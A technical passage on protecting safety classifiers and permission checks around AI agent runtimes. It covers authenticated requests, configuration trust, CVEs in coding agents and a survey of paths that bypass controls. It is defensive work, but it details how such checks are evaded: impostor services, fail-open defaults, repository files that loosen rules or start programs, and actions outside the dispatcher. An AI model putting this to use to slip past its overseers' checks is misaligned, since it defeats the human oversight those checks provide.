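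A weaker arrangement is to listen on "localhost", the machine's own network address, and accept any request. This keeps out direct connections from other machines but doesn't establish which local program is calling. Microsoft cites two published vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol software that show the danger. In CVE-2025-49596, MCP Inspector, a developer tool for testing servers, let unauthenticated callers run code. CVE-2025-66416 concerns the protocol's Python library and DNS rebinding, in which a hostile website changes the address behind its own name so that a visitor's browser treats a service on the visitor's machine as part of the site.

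The mistake in such cases is to assume that a local request must come from a program the user trusts. Microsoft describes both flaws as implementation bugs that need software patches. Neither product is a safety check, but a classifier that listens on localhost without authentication relies on the same assumption. A local check can avoid this mistake by requiring a credential from every caller and refusing requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name.

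### Shared keys

The simplest method that works across a network is a shared key, a long random string that the caller includes in every request to prove that it has the key. OPA calls such a key a bearer token, because any caller that has it is accepted.

Every request contains the whole secret. A thief who finds it in a log, a settings file or an unencrypted connection can use it from anywhere until someone replaces it. OPA's maintainers advise operators not to pass credentials on the command line and to restrict access to files that hold them in plain text. In their examples, the tokens may be stored in the authorization policy, so a client allowed to read policies could presumably read other clients' tokens.

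An operator can turn on authentication in Open Policy Agent without gaining protection. In token mode, the software extracts the token and passes it to an authorization policy, but the operator must write the policy that checks it. Shared keys are easy to set up, but most of the work comes later, when the operator has to replace a key on every machine that uses it.

### One signed request in full

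A signed request keeps the key off the network. Suppose the refund runtime and the check share a random 256-bit key $k$. Before issuing the refund, the runtime assembles a message $m$:

- operation: judge a tool call
- caller: refund-runtime
- time: 7 October 2026, 09:15:00 UTC
- nonce: a fresh random 128-bit number, which the runtime will never use again
- session: 7731
- action: refund function, order 1182, 40 euros

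It then computes a tag

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, m)$$

and sends $m$ and $t$. HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message of any length into a short string, here 256 bits. Anyone who has $k$ can recompute the tag. Without $k$ there is no practical way to find the right tag for a new message, however many old messages and tags one has collected.

The check handles the request in this order:

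1. It looks up the key for "refund-runtime", computes the tag over the message as it arrived, and refuses the request if the two tags differ.
2. It compares the time with its own clock and refuses a difference of more than 30 seconds.
3. It searches its list of recent nonces, refuses the request if the nonce is there, and otherwise adds it.
4. It confirms that this caller may ask about refunds and that session 7731 belongs to it.
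5. It judges the action.
6. It returns the verdict with the same nonce and a new tag, computed with $k$ over the word "reply", the nonce and the verdict.

The runtime recomputes the tag on the reply and compares the nonce before accepting the verdict. The word "reply" prevents anyone from passing off a request's tag as a reply's.

Suppose a thief on the network copies the request. If the thief changes 40 euros to 4,000, the tags won't match at step 1. If the thief resends the original at 09:15:10, the check finds the nonce in its list at step 3. By 09:20 the check may have deleted the nonce, but the request fails at step 2 because its time is too old. The time limit also keeps the list of nonces short. A message from a runtime whose clock is 30 seconds fast stays acceptable for 60 seconds, so at 200 requests a second the check has to store at most 12,000 nonces, or about 190 kilobytes.

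The check must verify the tag before it stores the nonce. Otherwise, an outsider could fill the list with junk nonces. If several copies of the check share the work, they need a common list, or one copy would accept a message that another had already processed. When the runtime's networking code resends a request after a delay, the check will refuse the duplicate unless the runtime signs it again with a new nonce.

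The tag proves that someone who holds $k$ composed this exact message recently. But the runtime and the check both hold $k$, so the shop could not use its log to prove to an outsider that the runtime, rather than the check, wrote the request. A public-key signature would fix this, because the runtime signs with a private key and the check has only the matching public key. Neither the tag nor a signature helps if a thief copies the signing key from the runtime's machine, or if the runtime later sends a different refund to the payment service.

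### Certificates for programs

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, the server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too. The certificates in OPA's example carry names such as spiffe://example.com/client-1, which follow the format of SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs.

The Open Policy Agent example tests three callers. Client 1 has a valid certificate, and the access list permits it to query data, so it gets an answer. Client 2 has a valid certificate from the same certificate authority, but its entry in the access list is empty, so the server refuses the query. A caller without a certificate fails during connection setup, before the server consults any policy. The maintainers warn against revealing to unauthorized clients, in the refusal message, which paths are open.

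The private key never crosses the network, and each connection uses fresh encryption keys, so a recording of the traffic is normally useless to a thief. But a copied key file works until the certificate expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the client certificates in the example last 10 days, but someone then has to keep issuing and installing new ones. OPA reloads its own renewed certificate only if the operator sets how often it should check for one. CNCF's *OPA security self-assessment*, published by the foundation that hosts the project, lists issuing identities to programs as a non-goal, so the shop would need another system for that.

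Turning on mutual TLS also does not close any unencrypted entry points the operator has left open. The guide therefore recommends a policy that refuses every request whose caller has not been identified.

### Tokens issued for one service

Copilot Studio's outside check uses OAuth, a standard in which an identity provider issues short-lived tokens to programs. The provider here is Microsoft Entra ID. Microsoft describes the setup from the administrator's side:

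1. The administrator registers an application with Entra ID and enters its identifier, along with the address of the outside check, in Copilot Studio's settings.
2. The administrator adds a federated credential, which names the issuer and subject that Entra ID should accept when someone requests a token for the application. The subject encodes both the organisation's identifier and the check's address. No password is stored anywhere.
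3. Copilot Studio obtains a token and sends it with each request.
4. The check validates the token and decides whether to serve this application.

The token's only audience is the check's own address, so a malicious check could not use it to access another service that verifies the audience. It is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can call that one check until the token expires. This method also takes work to set up, and the agent cannot authenticate while the identity provider is down.

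Microsoft leaves the last step, deciding which applications may call the check, to the check's developer, and suggests using a list of permitted application identifiers or roles. A developer who verified tokens but skipped this step would accept every application that can obtain a valid token for the service. The token also does little to identify the acting agent, because administrators configure the connection for a whole environment, which may contain many agents.

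Copilot Studio's fail-open default is more serious, because it also applies when the check returns an error, and Microsoft's interface includes authentication failure among those errors. So if someone removes the application from the check's list of permitted callers, the check will reject every request, and the agents will apparently keep running their tools. The more strictly the shop limits who can call the check, the more it needs the other setting, which blocks the query.

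### Cloud access policies

On AWS, a program acts under a role, which is a named set of permissions, and access policies state what each role may do and under what conditions. AWS describes a condition that lets a role call a model only if the request names a particular guardrail. An organisation-wide policy can refuse every direct model call that names no guardrail, while letting each account choose its guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets a central security team apply one guardrail to all model calls across the organisation's accounts.

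AWS warns that once an operator enforces a guardrail, model calls fail for any caller without permission to apply it. Copilot Studio does the opposite by default. Blocking the calls is safer for a shop that sends refunds, though a forgotten permission could take the support agent offline. AWS strongly recommends testing each caller's permission before turning enforcement on.

However, these policies govern calls to the model, not the runtime's later call to the payment service. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* points out that guardrails on the model do not check the inputs the agent passes to a tool. It proposes a hook, a function in the runtime that submits those inputs to a guardrail and cancels the tool call if the guardrail intervenes. The access policy still controls who may apply the guardrail, but the check on the refund is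 advisory again. AWS's sample code submits only text inputs, so it would not send an order number or amount stored as a number.

An accepted request proves that the caller held credentials for the role and met the policy's conditions, such as a permitted network address. Any code inside the runtime can use the same credentials. Anyone who copies them can use them elsewhere until they expire, unless an address condition blocks the request.

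The main difficulty is understanding how the policies combine. A policy on a private network connection covers only traffic that uses that connection, and an organisation's policy covers only callers inside the organisation. AWS notes that only the connection's policy applies to a caller from outside the account. AWS also advises operators to review their lists of forbidden operations whenever Bedrock gains new ones, because older lists won't include them.

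### Making sure that the check is genuine

The runtime also has to establish that the real check is answering it. An impostor that answers in place of the check can reply "allow" to everything. It also receives whatever the runtime sends, which may include customers' messages.

TLS is the usual defence, since the check must prove that it controls the private key for the name on its certificate. This works only if the runtime verifies the certificate. The setup guide for Open Policy Agent uses a test command with verification switched off, because the example certificate is self-signed, meaning that no outside authority vouches for it. The project warns against relying on such certificates outside development. If a programmer copied the test option into the shop's runtime, the connection would be encrypted, but the runtime would not verify which server it had reached.

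TLS also doesn't help if a settings file has replaced the check's address, because the runtime will then correctly verify the wrong server. Copilot Studio offers some protection against this because the federated credential contains the check's address. If an administrator changes the address in only one place, the runtime will fail to get a token and the settings page won't save the change.

On a local socket, the runtime can use the operating system to look up which account is listening, just as the check looks up the runtime's account. The shop should also prevent other accounts from creating a file at the socket's location, or an impostor could start first and take the check's place. If an intermediate server ends the TLS connection and passes messages on, the signed reply in the worked example still lets the runtime detect whether that server has changed "block" to "allow", provided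 the server does not have the key.

### What a credential cannot prove

Suppose an attacker alters the refund runtime's code. The altered program runs under the same account, reads the same key and presents the same certificate, so the check still identifies its caller correctly. But the program can sign a request that describes a 40-euro refund, pass all the steps in the worked example, receive a genuine "allow", and then send 4,000 euros to a different customer.

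Protecting the credential better does little to stop an altered runtime from using it. A hardware module can keep a private key from being copied, but the altered runtime can still use the module to sign. Short-lived tokens expire, but the runtime can request new ones in the ordinary way. These measures are worth having because they make a stolen credential harder to use on another machine, but an attacker who controls the runtime can use the credential there. A credential identifies its holder but doesn't show whether the holder's code is intact, which attestation tries to establish.

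## Which configuration sources a check can believe

The refund runtime reads the classifier's address, rules and list of exempt tools from settings. Anyone who can change those settings can disable the check without altering the runtime's code or invalidating the credential. An attacker can do this deliberately, and an employee can do it by mistake.

### What the settings decide

| Setting | In the shop | What a bad value does |
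|---|---|---|
| Whether the check runs | A switch between enforcing verdicts and only recording them | The runtime ignores every "block" |
| Rules and thresholds | Refunds above 100 euros go to a person | A limit of 100,000 euros lets almost any refund through |
| Which service answers | The classifier's network address | An impostor can allow everything |
| Which tools are exempt | Order lookups skip the classifier | With the refund function on the list, the classifier never receives a refund |
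| What happens on error | The runtime refuses the refund if no verdict arrives | An overloaded classifier blocks nothing |

In the earlier formula, a longer list of exempt tools lowers $s$, the share of harmful actions that the runtime submits. Looser rules, a false address or a lenient response to errors lower $d$, the share that the check detects. A switch left on "record only" makes $o$ zero.

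Most of the documented failures come from coding agents, which read settings from many places. Suppose the shop's programmer uses Claude Code to maintain the refund runtime. According to Anthropic, its settings can come from:

- managed settings, which the shop's administrator deploys;
- a user file in the programmer's home directory, which covers all her projects;
- a project file in the repository, the shared folder of code, which reaches everyone who works on it;
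- a local file, also in the project folder, for one person's preferences.

The programmer can also set options when she starts a session.

### Who should be able to write them

The runtime should be able to request verdicts from the check but not change it, and no one else whose actions the check judges should be able to write its settings either. For a coding agent, this excludes the model and anyone who can add files to the repository, because the files an agent reads can influence what it does. It is less clear whether the programmer should be able to write the settings. On a personal project she decides what her agent may do, but at work her employer may want limits that she can't remove.

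Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a classifier that judges Claude Code's tool calls and follows most of this rule. The classifier takes its rules from managed settings, the user file and options set at launch, but not from the two files in the project folder. Otherwise a repository, or a program that writes to the folder during a build, could add its own permissions. Before version 2.1.207, the classifier also took rules from one of those two files, the local one, which a repository could include.

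However, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the model that a project can supply. Anthropic's example, an instruction never to force-push (overwrite the shared history of the code), makes the check stricter. But Anthropic describes nothing that would stop the file from loosening the check, so a contributor might be able to use it that way. Ray's experiment, in which a claim of prior approval swayed most of the judge models, suggests that it is worth testing how much the file can loosen the check.

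### Discovery

The runtime first has to find its settings. When someone starts an interactive session in a new folder, Claude Code shows a workspace trust dialog asking whether they trust it. Until the user answers, the runtime should use nothing from the folder that could start a program or change a check. This is difficult because the runtime also calls other programs, which look for their own settings.

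Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, can run commands named in a repository's own configuration. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that the company Manifold Security had found in seven coding agents. One of Git's performance settings names a command for finding changed files, and Git reads this setting from the repository. The agents called Git in the background to learn which branch they were on and which files had changed, so Git ran whatever command the repository named, with the user's privileges and outside the agent's sandbox. The runtime called Git without any request from the model, so there was no tool call to check.

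An ordinary clone of a repository does not copy this configuration, so the repository has to arrive as files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had signed in.

| Agent | Affected versions | State on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
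| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Claude Code, main flaw | Confirmed on 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second path | Confirmed on 2.1.252 | No fix yet |
| Cursor | Not stated | Fixed |
| Hermes Agent | Confirmed on 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | No fix yet |
| Qwen Code | Confirmed on 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | No fix yet |
| Grok Build | Confirmed on 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | No fix yet |

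OpenAI published advisories for Codex on the same day, warning that the attacker's code could read, change or delete the user's files. Anthropic had already changed Claude Code in version 2.0.34, from November 2025, so that it would not run the Git command until the user accepted the dialog, although the company Sonar found that a related issue remained. Manifold found the old start-up behavior again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026. A fix to the start-up order evidently needs a permanent test, because a later change can undo it without anyone noticing.

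Manifold recommends that the agent override the dangerous setting each time it calls Git in the background, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, tested this on one version of Git. The override stopped the command, while a widely cited Git protection from 2022 did not. But the override covers only one setting, and Manifold warns that any Git setting that names a program can run it.

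A runtime is safer if it reads nothing from a project folder until the user decides whether to trust it. In an untrusted folder, IBM's coding agent Bob ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to its Model Context Protocol servers, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. It also asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval. The code editor Zed opens every project in a restricted mode for a similar reason. These designs help only if the restriction also covers the programs that the runtime calls, and only until the user clicks "trust", which people will do quickly if the tool is of little use without it.

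### Precedence

When two sources give different values for the same setting, the runtime needs a rule for combining them. Often the more specific source wins, so a project can override a person's usual preferences. This is convenient for a setting like indent width but dangerous for a service's address, because the most specific source is often a file that other people can edit.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported three Claude Code flaws they found for the security company Check Point. In one, CVE-2026-21852, a project file could replace the address of Anthropic's service. Claude Code then sent requests to the new address before the user had answered the trust dialog, and every request contained the user's secret API key. The Hacker News gives 2.0.65 as the first fixed version.

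Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user has accepted the dialog. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from another security company, Adversa AI, says the fix bans project files from setting the address. If only the first account is true, accepting the dialog could still send the key to the wrong server. Donenfeld and Vanunu worked with Anthropic on the repairs, which favors their account, but an operator who depends on the fix should test it.

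In CVE-2026-33068, a project file could also turn off the trust dialog by selecting the mode in which Claude Code doesn't ask for permission. Adversa AI dates the flaw to March 2026 and says version 2.1.53 fixed it.

Merging the sources, instead of letting one win, causes a different problem. Claude Code's classifier combines the rules from all the sources it accepts. Let $H$ mean that an action matches a hard denial, $S$ that it matches a soft denial, and $A$ that it matches an exception. Let $I$ mean that the user has explicitly asked for exactly this action. Anthropic's order of precedence then amounts to

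$$\text{block} \iff H \lor (S \land \lnot A \land \lnot I)$$

Suppose the shop's administrator adds a soft denial, "never change the refund limit in production", and the programmer's user file contains the exception "changes to production settings are fine during a sale". During a sale, $S$ and $A$ are both true and $H$ is false, so the classifier should allow a change to the limit. The programmer can therefore cancel the administrator's rule even though she can't delete it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and advises administrators who need certainty to use the denial rules in managed settings, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier. A hard denial inside the classifier is firmer than a soft one, but it still depends on a language model interpreting it correctly.

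Someone can also remove rules by accident. A custom list replaces the built-in rules unless it includes an entry that stands for them. Anthropic warns that writing a new list of hard denials without that entry discards the built-in rule against data exfiltration. The documentation describes a command that prints the rules in force, which is a better guide than any one settings file.

### Approval

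A runtime may ask the user to approve the settings it finds. The first flaw in the Check Point report concerned hooks, which in Claude Code are commands that run at set moments. A team can use a hook as a check, for example to stop changes to production files. But hooks can come from the project file, so any contributor could add one that ran as soon as a session began. The user did see the trust dialog, but because it mentioned executing files "with your permission", Donenfeld and Vanunu expected a second prompt, and none appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the warning clearer in version 1.0.87.

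A project can define a Model Context Protocol server that runs as a local program, which Claude Code starts to find out which tools it offers. Anthropic had added a warning about such programs, but in CVE-2025-59536, a setting in the repository's own project file could approve them all. The program then started before the user could read the warning dialog. From version 1.0.111, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before starting any of these servers.

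According to Adversa AI, this changed the timing of the servers' start but still let the project approve them. In version 2.1.129, the project's servers started without another prompt once the user accepted a general prompt to trust the folder. An older dialog had warned about these servers and let the user trust the folder without them, but Claude Code had removed the warning and that option by then. Adversa AI found much the same behavior in Gemini CLI, which listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI, which gave a general warning about them, and Copilot CLI, which didn't mention them. All four tools preselected the option to trust the folder.

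Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. In its view, a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's entire configuration, and CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw only because the program ran before that consent. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but objects that the user doesn't know what accepting permits. The dialog's wording covers reading, editing and executing files "here", while a server can read the user's keys and other projects anywhere on the machine. Adversa AI has no survey of what developers believe they are approving, so it can't show how many misunderstand. But the wording does understate the access it grants, and listing the programs about to start would be an easy improvement.

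It is also odd that Claude Code ignored classifier rules in a project file but accepted a setting there that starts programs. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic answered that the more strictly guarded settings belong to a different surface, where the extra warnings are only an additional layer of defence. Anthropic's current security documentation says that a project's servers have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip.

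An automated build server has nobody present to answer a dialog. In August 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code turns off trust verification when it runs non-interactively. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub build component also enables the project's servers automatically. A stranger could therefore propose a code change that runs a program on the machine that holds the build server's credentials. Adversa AI advises teams to run the agent only on code that someone has already reviewed, and to keep production secrets off the machine.

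### Reloading after approval

Suppose the programmer trusted the refund repository in January. In August, a stranger submits a bug fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. To review it, she switches to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the code, and opens Claude Code. The Claude Code settings files in that branch may differ from those she trusted.

The security researcher Kevin Breen demonstrated this case in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026; RCE stands for remote code execution). The branch added a server definition missing from the original repository. When Breen opened the branch, Claude Code immediately started the server's program, without a new prompt and before he typed anything. Breen reports that this happened even when the user had not signed in.

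Anthropic replied that the behavior was "working as designed". When users trust a folder, that trust covers its configuration and anything they later check out there, including other branches. A malicious branch in a trusted repository is therefore outside the dialog's threat model. Anthropic added that Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor treats trusted folders the same way. Breen agrees that this accurately describes the model but thinks the model is wrong, because trusting a repository is not the same as trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it.

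Others had raised a related case, in which an approved server keeps its name but its command changes. In March 2026, felixbillieres reported in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code stored only the server's name when a user approved it. Anthropic answered that an attacker who can change the configuration file, for instance through an accepted pull request, already has significant trust in the project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes similar reports to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which declined to treat the behavior as a vulnerability.

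Anthropic's answer to felixbillieres is reasonable for an *accepted* change, because someone with authority over the project has let it in. It is much weaker in Breen's case, because the stranger has no authority over the project and the programmer opened the branch to decide whether to accept it. Reviewing strange code can be risky even without an agent, since running its tests also runs the stranger's code. But the programmer chooses to run those tests, whereas someone who opens an agent to read a change has not obviously chosen to run anything.

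Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code supports both sides, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Mindgard cites documentation saying that users must confirm a server again after its configuration changes. However, *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states that a project's servers can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project, which supports Anthropic. These statements may both be true in different parts of the product, because the editor supports several agent runtimes and Microsoft warns users not to assume that a setting for one protects another.

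OpenAI objected that if every developer tool asked for approval again after each change, users would tire of the prompts and approve them all. Mindgard replies that these files rarely change, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week. Mindgard gives no measurements, but the shop could check its own history. If three of the last 1,000 changes touched a file that can start programs, the new rule would have caused only three prompts, and the case for asking again would be strong.

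### Tying approval to content

Both Breen and Mindgard propose storing a hash of the configuration with the approval. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. For a file $f$, the runtime stores $h = \mathrm{SHA256}(f)$ when the user approves it and computes the hash again at each start. If the hashes differ, the runtime stops, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again. In Breen's case, the runtime would have shown the programmer the branch's new server before running that server's program.

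Cursor made a similar change in 2025. It had also tied approval to a server's name, and Mindgard reports that Cursor released a fixed version 13 days after Check Point disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-54136. Mindgard also reports that OpenAI's Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel an old approval.

A hash of a hook's definition does not detect changes to the files that the definition refers to. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex asks users to review the exact definition, but not the contents of those files. If the definition runs a script called "check-refunds", a stranger can rewrite the script without changing the definition. Mindgard therefore recommends hashing the referenced files as well. If the definition downloads its program from the internet, hashing local files is not enough, because the program can change while they stay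 the same. The definition would have to name a fixed version of the program and its hash.

The runtime must also load the same bytes it hashed, because the file could change between hashing and loading. Breen concedes that some users will click through the prompt, and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes. That attacker may need little access. Mitiga shows that a hook in a trusted project can edit Claude Code's configuration in the user's home directory, and if the hashes are stored there too, the same hook could replace them.

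### When no policy loads

A check can also fail because it finds no rules. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the Agent Governance Toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy, but allows every action if no policies are loaded.

The two behaviors are consistent with how many rule engines work. The engine looks for a rule that matches the action and returns a default answer if it finds none. With an empty set of rules, every action gets the default, which here is "allow". No error occurs, so the protection against errors never applies. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, and a dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although the toolkit enforces no rules.

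Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which the toolkit denies every action that no rule allows. If the shop forgot to load its policies in this mode, all refunds would stop, and customers' complaints would expose the mistake the same day. Under the permissive default, the shop might not find the mistake until a fraudulent refund had gone out. Microsoft also provides one command that verifies the loaded policies and another that checks whether the components have started properly.

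As of May 2026, Microsoft listed a start-up warning about missing policies as still in development. Later versions may not include it, and strict mode is safer even if they do, because a warning can go unread.

### Settings that only an administrator can change

An administrator can protect a check's settings by putting them where neither the repository nor the agent can write. In Claude Code, managed settings override every other level, though for a few settings a stricter value from a lower level still applies. Adversa AI recommends using managed settings to turn off automatic approval of a project's servers and to list the permitted ones. Its technology chief, Alex Polyakov, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company has not often seen customers do this, but this is one vendor's impression rather than a count.

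The way these settings reach a machine can undo the protection. They can come from Anthropic's servers, from the software that manages an organization's devices, or from a system file. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others' contents. If the shop has 20 prohibitions in a system file and someone then chooses a default model in Anthropic's online console, most of the prohibitions stop applying because the console outranks the file. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. An administrator can merge the sources instead, but then permissions from lower-ranked sources also take effect.

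Users can also edit some managed settings. One Windows location is writable by the user, and so is the system folder when Claude Code runs in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Claude Code gives the Windows location the lowest rank and ignores it whenever an administrator's source is present, but an organization that relied on that location alone would not be able to stop users from changing the settings.

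The policy also may not apply when the programmer works on another machine. A session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read the settings on her laptop, so the shop would need to deliver them from Anthropic's servers. If a policy from those servers changes a hook or an environment variable, an interactive session waits for her to accept it, and a session she leaves open for weeks can have an outdated policy. A program with administrator rights can rewrite the system file, so she shouldn't run her agent with those rights.

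### Signed policies

When a check runs on many machines, the employee responsible for refunds can sign the shop's policy file with a private key that no runtime holds. Every copy of the check verifies the signature with the matching public key before using the rules, so an attacker who can write to the file can't produce a new policy that passes verification.

The attacker can, however, bring back an old one. Suppose version 6 of the policy let the agent refund up to 500 euros, and version 7 lowered the limit to 100. Version 6 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who kept a copy could put it back. To prevent this rollback, the check remembers the highest version it has accepted, $v_{\max}$, and accepts a policy $p$ only if

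$$\text{signature valid} \;\land\; v(p) \ge v_{\max} \;\land\; t < e(p)$$

where $v(p)$ is the policy's version number, $t$ is the current time and $e(p)$ is the policy's expiry date. The version number and the expiry date must be part of the signed text. After the check has accepted version 7, it refuses version 6. If the shop wants the old limit back, it signs the old rules again as version 8.

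The expiry date deals with an attacker who blocks updates. Without it, a check that never received version 8 would keep using version 7 forever. But the shop then has to keep issuing policies on time. If it releases one daily, a seven-day lifetime lets it miss several releases before refunds stop, while a one-day lifetime leaves almost no room for a failed release.

The check must keep $v_{\max}$ where the attacker can't reset it. This is harder when the check runs in a container, a packaged environment that starts afresh each time and so loses the record of version 7. The shop could build a minimum version into the container or have the check get $v_{\max}$ from a separate server. The public key needs the same protection, since anyone who can replace it can make the check accept a policy they signed themselves. A signature doesn't show that the rules are good. If the employee signs an empty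 policy, the check will accept it and apply its default answer.

### A test refund at start-up

The shop can catch many of these mistakes by testing the check before the agent starts work. The runtime submits a refund that the rules must refuse, such as 1,000,000 euros on a test order, and begins serving customers only if the verdict is "block". This test would detect an empty policy under a permissive default, an exemption for the refund function, or an impostor that allows everything.

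If the shop tests a check only by submitting a forbidden refund, a crashed check could pass, because a runtime that fails closed refuses every refund. The shop should therefore also submit a harmless refund that the rules must allow, and confirm that the expected rule caused the first refusal. The test should follow the same path as a real refund, including the code that acts on the verdict. If the runtime only records verdicts, the check will correctly return "block" but the runtime will still issue the refund. To find this fault safely, the shop can connect the test to a copy of the payment service that moves no money, and confirm that the forbidden refund never reaches it.

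Two test refunds exercise only a few rules, so a change that raised the limit from 100 to 500 euros would pass the test. Adding a refund of 101 euros would catch it. The test also covers the settings only at the moment it runs. The shop should repeat it whenever the check loads a new policy, and at intervals in between, because a file can change without notice.

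## Which actions reach the check at all

Even if the shop's runtime is honest, the classifier can authenticate it, and nobody has tampered with the settings, the classifier can judge only the actions that pass through the point where the shop installed it. In the refund example, that point is the runtime's dispatcher, the code that receives a tool call from the model and runs the matching function. Refunds pass through the dispatcher, but if the runtime uses its own code to save each conversation to a file, there is no tool call and the classifier receives nothing to judge. The coding agents that called Git in the background had the same gap.

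*Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime with a gate for tool calls, points out that two tools can have the same effect but go through different checks. A gate should therefore report which kinds of effect it covers. *guardscope* offers a way to produce and test such a report.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* lists 15 paths, in nine families, by which a model's decisions take effect in real runtimes. The list was settled in discussion with two AI models, which doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

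| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the runtime | A tool that only computes in memory; a direct file or network operation by code in the runtime |
| Programs it starts | One that finishes within the tool call; one that keeps running afterwards |
| Network connections | A direct connection to an outside service; a request through a helper on the same machine |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over the web |
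| Local tool server | A tool call through the server's input and output; a tool call over another local channel |
| Nested calls | A tool whose own code calls a tool server |
| Delegation | A task that the runtime hands to a second agent |
| Deferred execution | A task that the runtime hands to a scheduler or background service |
| Outside tool dispatch | An effect that the runtime produces from the model's text without a tool call; a protocol request other than a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the runtime |

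Timing explains some of these distinctions. When a program finishes within the tool call that started it, the check on that call covers the program too, but if the program keeps running after the call ends, its later operations get no new check.

*guardscope* then considers eight places to put a control and works out what should happen on each path:

- "Checked" means that the action crosses a point where the control evaluates it, whatever the verdict.
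- "Bypassed" means that the action crosses no such point and nothing else stops it.
- "Prevented" means that something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action without judging it.

A few results depend on how the operator connects the parts. For example, a permission system covers a second agent only if that agent shares the first one's dispatcher or inherits its settings.

Prevention can stop good actions as well as bad ones. If the shop's network blocks direct connections to the payment service, a refund sent that way fails even when the customer is owed the money, but the failure is at least noticeable. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) makes this point about a gate that developers must wrap around each tool. If they forget one tool, its actions skip the gate silently, whereas with a block in the operating system, the same mistake would cause a visible error.

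The next table counts the derived results for each placement.

| Placement | What a control there can inspect | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | Contents of the tool requests | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | The same | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | The same | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
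| The runtime's own permission system | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | Both sets of information | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the runtime | Argument values | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The permission system's five paths are tools that compute in memory, programs that finish within a tool call, and the three kinds of direct call to a tool server. The kernel covers everything except tools that compute in memory, which never need it, and work handed to a scheduler, where coverage depends on how the work eventually runs.

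Five paths cross no control below the kernel: direct operations by code in the runtime, requests through a local helper, scheduled tasks, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the runtime. Combining controls below the kernel adds no coverage on these paths, but it can on others. In *guardscope*'s derivation, the permission system alone leaves nine paths bypassed. Adding the most thorough gateway design would prevent one of them and make three conditional, leaving only these five bypassed. The paper's conclusion that combining such controls adds information but no coverage is therefore too strong as a general statement.

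The row for the permission system plus a gateway also seems to understate coverage. It lists nested calls and protocol requests other than tool calls as bypassed, although a gateway alone covers them in some setups. Adding a permission system wouldn't remove that coverage, so the row should probably show three paths as conditional and seven as bypassed.

The researchers also sorted existing products by placement, mostly from documentation. Gateways formed the largest group. Apart from isolation platforms, ActPlane was the only product at the kernel. The paper *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a policy engine that attaches to hooks, which are points in the kernel where added code can observe or stop an operation.

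### What happened in the runs

A control's own log cannot reveal which actions it missed. If seven actions reach the control and eight do not, the log will contain seven decisions and look complete. *guardscope* therefore compares the log with an independent record from the kernel:

1. It sets up a placement with a real control and submits an action that the policy must deny. The test starts only after the control has refused the action and logged the refusal.
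2. It makes a real runtime carry out 15 fixed actions. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. A separate sensor called Tracee records what the kernel observes.
4. It matches the control's decisions to the kernel's record. An action that took effect without a decision counts as bypassed, and a denial counts only if the kernel's record confirms that the action did not happen.

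The researchers tested all eight placements with a runtime called Pi. They repeated the basic gateway test with a second runtime, OpenClaw, and got the same counts. The main gateway control came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

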